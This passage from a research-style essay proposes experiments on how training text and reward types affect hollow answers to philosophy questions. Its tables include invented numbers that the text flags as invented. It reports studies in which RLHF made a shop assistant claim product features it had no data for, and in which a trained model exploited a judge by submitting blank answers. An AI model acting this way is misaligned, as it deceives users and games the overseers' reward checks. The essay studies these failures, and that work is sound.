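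The questions in the second step need checkable answers, such as whether an argument is valid. Afterwards, every copy answers uncheckable questions, and raters score the answers for hollowness. Lower hollowness under the checkable reward would support the neglect version of the verifiability explanation. To test the damage version, researchers can repeat the experiment with mathematics questions in the second step and see whether the checkable reward makes the philosophy answers hollower.

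The copies of the model trained on random reward serve as a placebo group. They write as many answers and go through as many updates as the copies trained on a checkable reward, but their reward scores contain no information about the answers. The difference between the two groups is therefore the effect of the information in the checkable reward.

All eight versions should use the same amount of compute. Their answers should also be equal in length, because a reward can make answers longer and leave more room for padding. Researchers can ask for 150 words in every test, but they should also report results without a limit, since training may cause hollow output partly by making answers longer.

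Some fields, such as aesthetics, should appear in neither step. If curated text on ethics also makes answers about aesthetics less hollow, the model has learned more than a set of good points about ethics.

The starting checkpoint has to be good enough to sometimes produce output worth rewarding. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model, for correct answers to arithmetic problems. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points on average for an early checkpoint, but by 79.5 points for a late one that had started at 2.5%. Rewarding a model that can't yet write any substantive philosophy would have no effect, whichever explanation of hollow output is right.

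The same design can also test difficulty and consensus. For difficulty, researchers can ask both easy and hard questions. For consensus, they can split the preference treatment in two, with raters who share a standard in one half and raters who disagree in the other.

### Main effects and interactions

The numbers in this table are invented. Each is the share of hollow answers to uncheckable philosophy questions.

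| Text | No reward | Random reward | Preference reward | Checkable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 40% | 50% | 34% |
| Curated | 30% | 26% | 40% | 12% |

A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over the versions of the other factor. The ordinary row averages 41% and the curated row 27%, so the main effect of curated text is −14 points. Checkable reward lowers hollowness by 6 points compared with random reward after ordinary text, and by 14 points after curated text, so its main effect is −10 points.

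An interaction is the difference between two such effects:

(12 − 26) − (34 − 40) = −8 points

In this example, the checkable reward helps more if the model was trained on good text, perhaps because the model already produces some good answers, which the reward can make more common. The main effect of −10 doesn't match the reward's effect after either kind of text. A team that tested the reward only after ordinary text would find a fall of 6 points and might conclude that verifiability hardly matters.

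After training on curated text, even random reward lowers hollowness from 30% to 26%. Researchers who compared checkable reward only with no reward would therefore attribute an 18-point drop to the checkable reward, although the information in the scores accounts for only 14 of those points.

Each combination needs several training runs with different seeds, which fix the random choices in a run, such as the order of the questions. Suppose the results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points. With four seeds per combination, the margin of error is about 4 points for the main effect of the checkable reward and about 8 for the interaction. Reducing the interaction's margin to 4 points would take 16 seeds per combination, or 64 runs for the four combinations involved. Adding test questions wouldn't help, because it doesn't reduce the variation between runs.

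### Changing the text

In an early experiment on training text, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without picking the best ones. Then 425 people tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. Experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

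The GPT-3 result was striking, but it isn't evidence about hollowness. Participants only had to say which answer was Dennett's, so an empty answer that sounded like him would have counted as a success. All four of the model's answers also came from the fine-tuned version, so the experiment can't show how much the fine-tuning contributed. In a new experiment, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on Dennett's writing and another on the same amount of ordinary philosophy, then have raters score both for hollowness on topics Dennett never wrote about.

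OLMo 2 is a more recent example. Its developers trained it on 3.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), mostly from the web, and then switched to a curated mixture. Mao and colleagues tested it on newly generated arithmetic problems. The first 5 billion tokens of the mixture raised its accuracy from 2.5% to 13.5% without any reward, though they amounted to only about a thousandth of its earlier training text. However, nobody trained a copy on 5 billion more tokens of ordinary web text for comparison. The mixture also included task-focused data that may have resembled the test, so the gain can't be attributed to better prose alone.

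Training on text also isn't free of reward-like signals. Suppose a question has one reference answer, and a model scores 1 for writing exactly that answer and 0 for anything else. Then

average score = probability that the model writes the reference answer

Training can raise the score only by making the reference answer more likely, as imitation does. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to derive a training method that includes imitation as one of its two parts.

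Curated text contains the judgment of the experts who picked it. If training on it makes output less hollow, the result shows that a model can learn expert judgment from examples, but not that it can do without that judgment. Researchers should at least remove any discussion of the test questions from both collections, so that the model can't learn the answers from the text.

Training text can also carry the effects of rewards given to other models. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* notes that even a checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning has probably learned from reasoning written by models trained with checkable rewards. Researchers can avoid this in the first step by using only text from before such models existed, but the starting checkpoint also needs to predate them or come from an open release whose data researchers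 can search.

Training on preference data changes both the text and the reward. Each comparison contains two answers, which may be new text for the model, and a rater's verdict, which is a new signal. If a stronger model wrote the answers, training directly on the comparisons also teaches the weaker model to imitate it. To isolate the effect of the verdicts, researchers can have the model write both answers in each pair, then train two copies on the same pairs, one with the raters' verdicts and the other with verdicts assigned at random.

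### Changing the reward

*Machine Bullshit* includes an experiment on preference reward in a simulated shop. An assistant advises a customer who wants a particular feature and can see only the prices. Depending on the scenario, the assistant's data list the cheapest product as having the feature, list it as lacking the feature, or leave this out. *Machine Bullshit* compares how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature before and after RLHF:

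| Assistant's data on the feature | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 6.4 |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% | 20.6 |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 15.8 |

The odds of a claim are its share divided by the remaining share. In the "unknown" row, the odds rose from 0.264 (20.9 ÷ 79.1) to 5.45 (84.5 ÷ 15.5), making them 20.6 times as high. The paper concludes that RLHF increases deception more when the truth is unknown. That conclusion depends on the measure, however, because the share of unfounded claims rose about fourfold in the "unknown" row and nearly sixfold in the "absent" row.

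The customer couldn't check the claims, so under the verifiability explanation this kind of reward should cause hollow output. The reward achieved its purpose, and over 80% of answers got the top satisfaction rating after training. The model's estimates of what was true didn't get much worse, but its claims depended on them much less, and its Bullshit Index rose by 0.285.

These unfounded claims aren't hollow, because a claim such as "this television has 8K resolution" can be wrong. RLHF made the assistant more definite. When its data didn't mention the feature, it expressed uncertainty in 62.3% of cases before RLHF and 9.7% afterwards.

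The "empty rhetoric" label is better evidence about hollowness. It became 39.8% more common in the shop, but only 9.4% more common in a test of assistants in many other roles and 6.1% in a test on political topics. RLHF therefore probably made this model's output somewhat hollower, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the task. A judge model assigned the label, and people don't agree much on when it applies.

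A shopping task can't show what raters reward in philosophy. The customer hopes to hear "yes", so a definite claim pleases them. Someone who asks about a promise made to someone who has died may not be hoping for any particular answer, and might prefer a vague answer to a view they reject. Each product also either has a given feature or lacks it, so the experiment can't show what happens when there is no agreed fact.

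The experiment also had no copies of the model trained with a checkable or random reward. A checkable reward would have been easy to add, since a program could compare the assistant's claims with the product data. Without a random reward, we can't tell how much of the change came from further training alone. Further training probably doesn't explain a 64-point rise in claims that please customers, but it could explain some of the smaller increases in empty rhetoric.

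### Random rewards and what the text already taught

Even random rewards can substantially improve a model's score. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with several kinds of reward. Correct rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 29.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Random rewards often did not improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

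Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to a detail of the training method. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If the scores are random, these changes should cancel out. But the method also lets a word's probability rise by only a limited amount in one update, for example by at most 20% of its current value. A word with a probability of 0.5 could gain 0.1, while a word with a probability of 0.01 could gain only 0.002. This may strengthen habits that are already common. One such habit was reasoning in code without running it, which rose from 65% of answers to over 90%.

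Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data included the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model could complete any problems from a newer set. When Wu and colleagues trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards produced steady gains. They also found that some of the improvement on MATH-500 came from adapting to the prompt format. The official chat format had lowered the model's initial score, and training largely restored it to the level the model already reached without that format.

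Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compare the scores in each paper with official results for the same models and argue that a trained model should at least beat an untrained one with a few worked examples in its prompt.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree with both the original explanation and the view that memorisation accounts for everything. They calculate that the limit on updates gives no useful learning signal, although it makes the model's answers less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which other researchers hadn't suspected of memorising the test. They suggest that random rewards do less harm to more accurate models because these write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

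Mao and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it learns from. They took one checkpoint from just before OLMo 2's switch to curated text and one from just after. They trained both on the same answers with the same random scores, 16 times for each set of answers.

| Who wrote the answers | Average gain of the earlier checkpoint | Average gain of the later checkpoint |
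|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets, so the difference must come from the models. Another test used random words as questions. Training one checkpoint on these with random rewards raised its accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction contains no mathematics, so it probably elicited skills the model already had.

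When each checkpoint wrote its own answers, random rewards added 4.3 points on average before the switch and 26.8 after it. This is an interaction between text and reward, like the one in the invented table. However, the interaction came from only four of the eight runs, which ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across 12 checkpoints from the curated stage, the average effect of random reward ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, so two careful teams with a few runs each could easily get opposite results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, treats the cause of the gains as an open question.

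Which explanation is right matters less for a study of hollowness. Training with checkable reward might make a model's philosophy less hollow only by bringing out a way of writing it had already learned from good text. If so, random reward should have much of the same effect. Random reward could also make the philosophy hollower, if most of the model's answers are already hollow and training strengthens its most common habits.

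### Rewards without a checker

In philosophy, a judge model is the obvious substitute for a checking program, but the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a judge model gave yes-or-no verdicts on mathematics answers. Training collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the model had learned to submit blank answers that the judge accepted.

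Three newer methods need a reference answer but no checking program or judge. In VeriFree, the method of Zhou and colleagues, the model writes its reasoning and a conclusion. A program then replaces the conclusion with the reference answer, and the reward is the probability the model gives that answer after its own reasoning. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable therefore gets a higher reward.

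Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the probabilities of the words in the reference answer, whereas VeriFree multiplies them. Suppose a three-word answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first rises to 0.05, the product becomes five times as large, but the average only rises from 0.54 to 0.55. The average is therefore less sensitive to a single unexpected word, such as a rare synonym. RLPR also subtracts what the reference answer would score without any reasoning:

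reward = average probability with reasoning − average probability without reasoning

If the subtraction gives a negative result, it counts as 0. This subtraction could help reduce hollow output. A stock phrase such as "it depends on your values" is easy to predict without any reasoning, so reasoning that leads to it should earn little reward.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, developed JEPO for long answers such as proofs, which a program can't check simply by matching them to a reference. Like VeriFree, JEPO combines a reward for reasoning with imitation of the reference answer. But JEPO trains the model to imitate the answer equally strongly after good and bad reasoning, while VeriFree gives imitation less weight after bad reasoning. For example, if the model reasons its way to 7 apples and the right answer is 6, JEPO trains it to write "6" as strongly as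 if its reasoning had led to 6.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on short-answer questions from many fields. They report results for philosophy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

| Model | Before training | Trained with a model as checker | Trained with VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 21.8% | 31.9% | 29.5% |
| 4B | 27.5% | 48.5% | 47.1% |
| 8B | 48.7% | 53.9% | 54.9% |

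Models trained with VeriFree did about as well as models trained with a learned checker, so a separate checker may not be necessary. But a multiple-choice answer can't be hollow, and some of the gain may come from learning the answer format.

Yu and colleagues excluded mathematics from their training questions, yet Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 63% to 78%. Training in other fields may have improved the model's mathematics. The model may also have adapted to the prompt format, or recalled problems it had memorised, as Wu and colleagues found for this model family. The score of a Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions rose only from 50.1% to 54.1%, which makes format adaptation and memorisation more plausible explanations.

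These methods allow two experiments that used to be difficult. The first trains copies of a model on the same text in different ways. Researchers collect a few thousand short expert answers to philosophical questions. One copy learns to imitate the answers, and another gets a reward only when its reasoning makes the expert answers more probable. A third copy gets the same reward, but with the answers shuffled among the questions, as a control. Any difference in hollowness between the copies must come from how they used the answers.

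The other experiment separates the effect of consensus from that of a consistent target. On questions that divide philosophers, one copy of the model gets reference answers from utilitarians, another gets them from critics of utilitarianism, and a third gets a random mixture of the two. If the first two copies become less hollow and the third doesn't, a consistent target is enough, even when philosophers disagree about it.

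Both experiments work best with short reference answers. Zhou and colleagues kept only answers of fewer than seven tokens. For a whole essay, the average probability would depend mostly on grammar and common words, so reasoning that led to the essay's main point would earn barely more reward than reasoning that missed it.

### Pairs of models with and without thinking

Some comparisons don't require any training, because companies have already released models in pairs. Cooper and colleagues compared ten such pairs of models with and without thinking. Each model's error score is the share of critique pairs it ranked in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs whose two critiques the expert had rated very differently. Random ratings scored 0.173, and the best model scored 0.080.

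As mentioned earlier, Cooper and colleagues found little difference and suspect that training on mathematics and code doesn't carry over to philosophy. But their ten pairs are of two kinds:

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Better with thinking | Worse with thinking | Same | Average change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with thinking on or off | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.000 |
| Two separately trained models | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.003 |

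In the six pairs that compare one model with thinking on and off, both versions have the same parameters and so the same training. Turning thinking off leaves any effects of checkable reward in place, so these pairs test whether reasoning at length helps and can't show whether the reward carried over. The four pairs of separately trained models are closer to the right comparison, but outsiders don't know how their training differed. The average change of 0.003 is also well within the margins of error, which were about 0.02 for each model.

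There are other reasons why thinking might not have helped. Claude Opus 4 already analysed the critiques step by step in its ordinary answers, so thinking may have added little. The task may also depend more on noticing one crucial point than on reasoning through many steps.

Multiple-choice results don't fully fit the guess about transfer either. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3 models on MMLU-Pro with thinking off and on:

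| Model | Philosophy | Mathematics | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 33.7% → 38.9% | 64.4% → 76.4% | 35.9% → 27.0% |
| 4B | 48.9% → 53.7% | 79.1% → 84.8% | 45.7% → 38.6% |
| 8B | 55.9% → 57.5% | 71.9% → 83.8% | 46.2% → 38.7% |

Thinking helped in philosophy, though less than in mathematics, and it hurt in engineering, where answers are often easy to check. The benefit evidently doesn't depend only on how easy a field's answers are to check.

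*Machine Bullshit* reports that asking models to reason before answering increased empty rhetoric, by 20.9% for GPT-4o-mini. This is a prompting effect in models from 2024, so it is weak evidence about models that developers have since trained to think. But it is a reason to score those models' final answers for hollowness rather than assume that more reasoning reduces it.

### Comparing published checkpoints

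Open model families allow a better comparison. Olmo 3 comes with its training data and with checkpoints from each stage, so anyone can give the same philosophical questions to the model before and after each kind of reward. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Checkpoint | Hollow answers |
|---|---|
| After text prediction | 36% |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 32% |
| After preference reward | 43% |
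| After checkable reward | 39% |

In this example, preference reward adds 11 points and checkable reward removes 4. But checkable reward might only be undoing some of the damage from preference reward, with no benefit on its own. Olmo 3's variant that goes straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning could help test this. If hollowness also fell in that variant, the benefit wouldn't depend on an earlier preference stage.

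Each stage in a published family is usually a single training run, so researchers can't see how much the results would vary between seeds. They can test several neighbouring checkpoints from each stage to see some of this variation. They can also rerun the last stage with random reward, which takes much less compute than training a model from scratch.

If the earliest checkpoint continues a question with more questions, raters shouldn't count that as hollow philosophy. To compare the checkpoints fairly, researchers can put the same few worked examples in every prompt, taken from another subject so that they don't demonstrate good philosophy. They should also test each checkpoint with and without its chat format, since the format alone lowered the scores of Qwen's untrained models.

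Since the training data are public, researchers can search them for the test questions and for good discussions of each topic. They can then compare topics that have many good discussions with topics that have few. If training with a checkable reward reduces hollowness only on the well-covered topics, it is probably bringing out what the model had already learned from the training data.

A single answer from each checkpoint may not show what the model can do. According to the post on intermediate checkpoints, models trained with checkable rewards beat earlier checkpoints when each gets one attempt at a mathematics or coding problem. With many attempts, the earlier checkpoints solved more problems in some studies, though other researchers dispute this. For philosophy, raters could score one random answer from each checkpoint and also the best of 20. If the later checkpoint's random answers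 are hollower but its best answers are just as good, training has made good answers rarer without removing the ability to write them, and better prompts or sampling might make them more common again.

The questions should include some that a good philosopher would refuse to answer as asked. The post suggests questions with a false premise, such as why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent (he didn't), and disputed questions worded as if they were settled, such as which moral theory is correct. Training with checkable reward might make a model worse on these questions if it teaches the model never to say "I don't know". Raters should score the answers for confidence as well as hollowness, because an answer like "utilitarianism is correct" is overconfident but definite.
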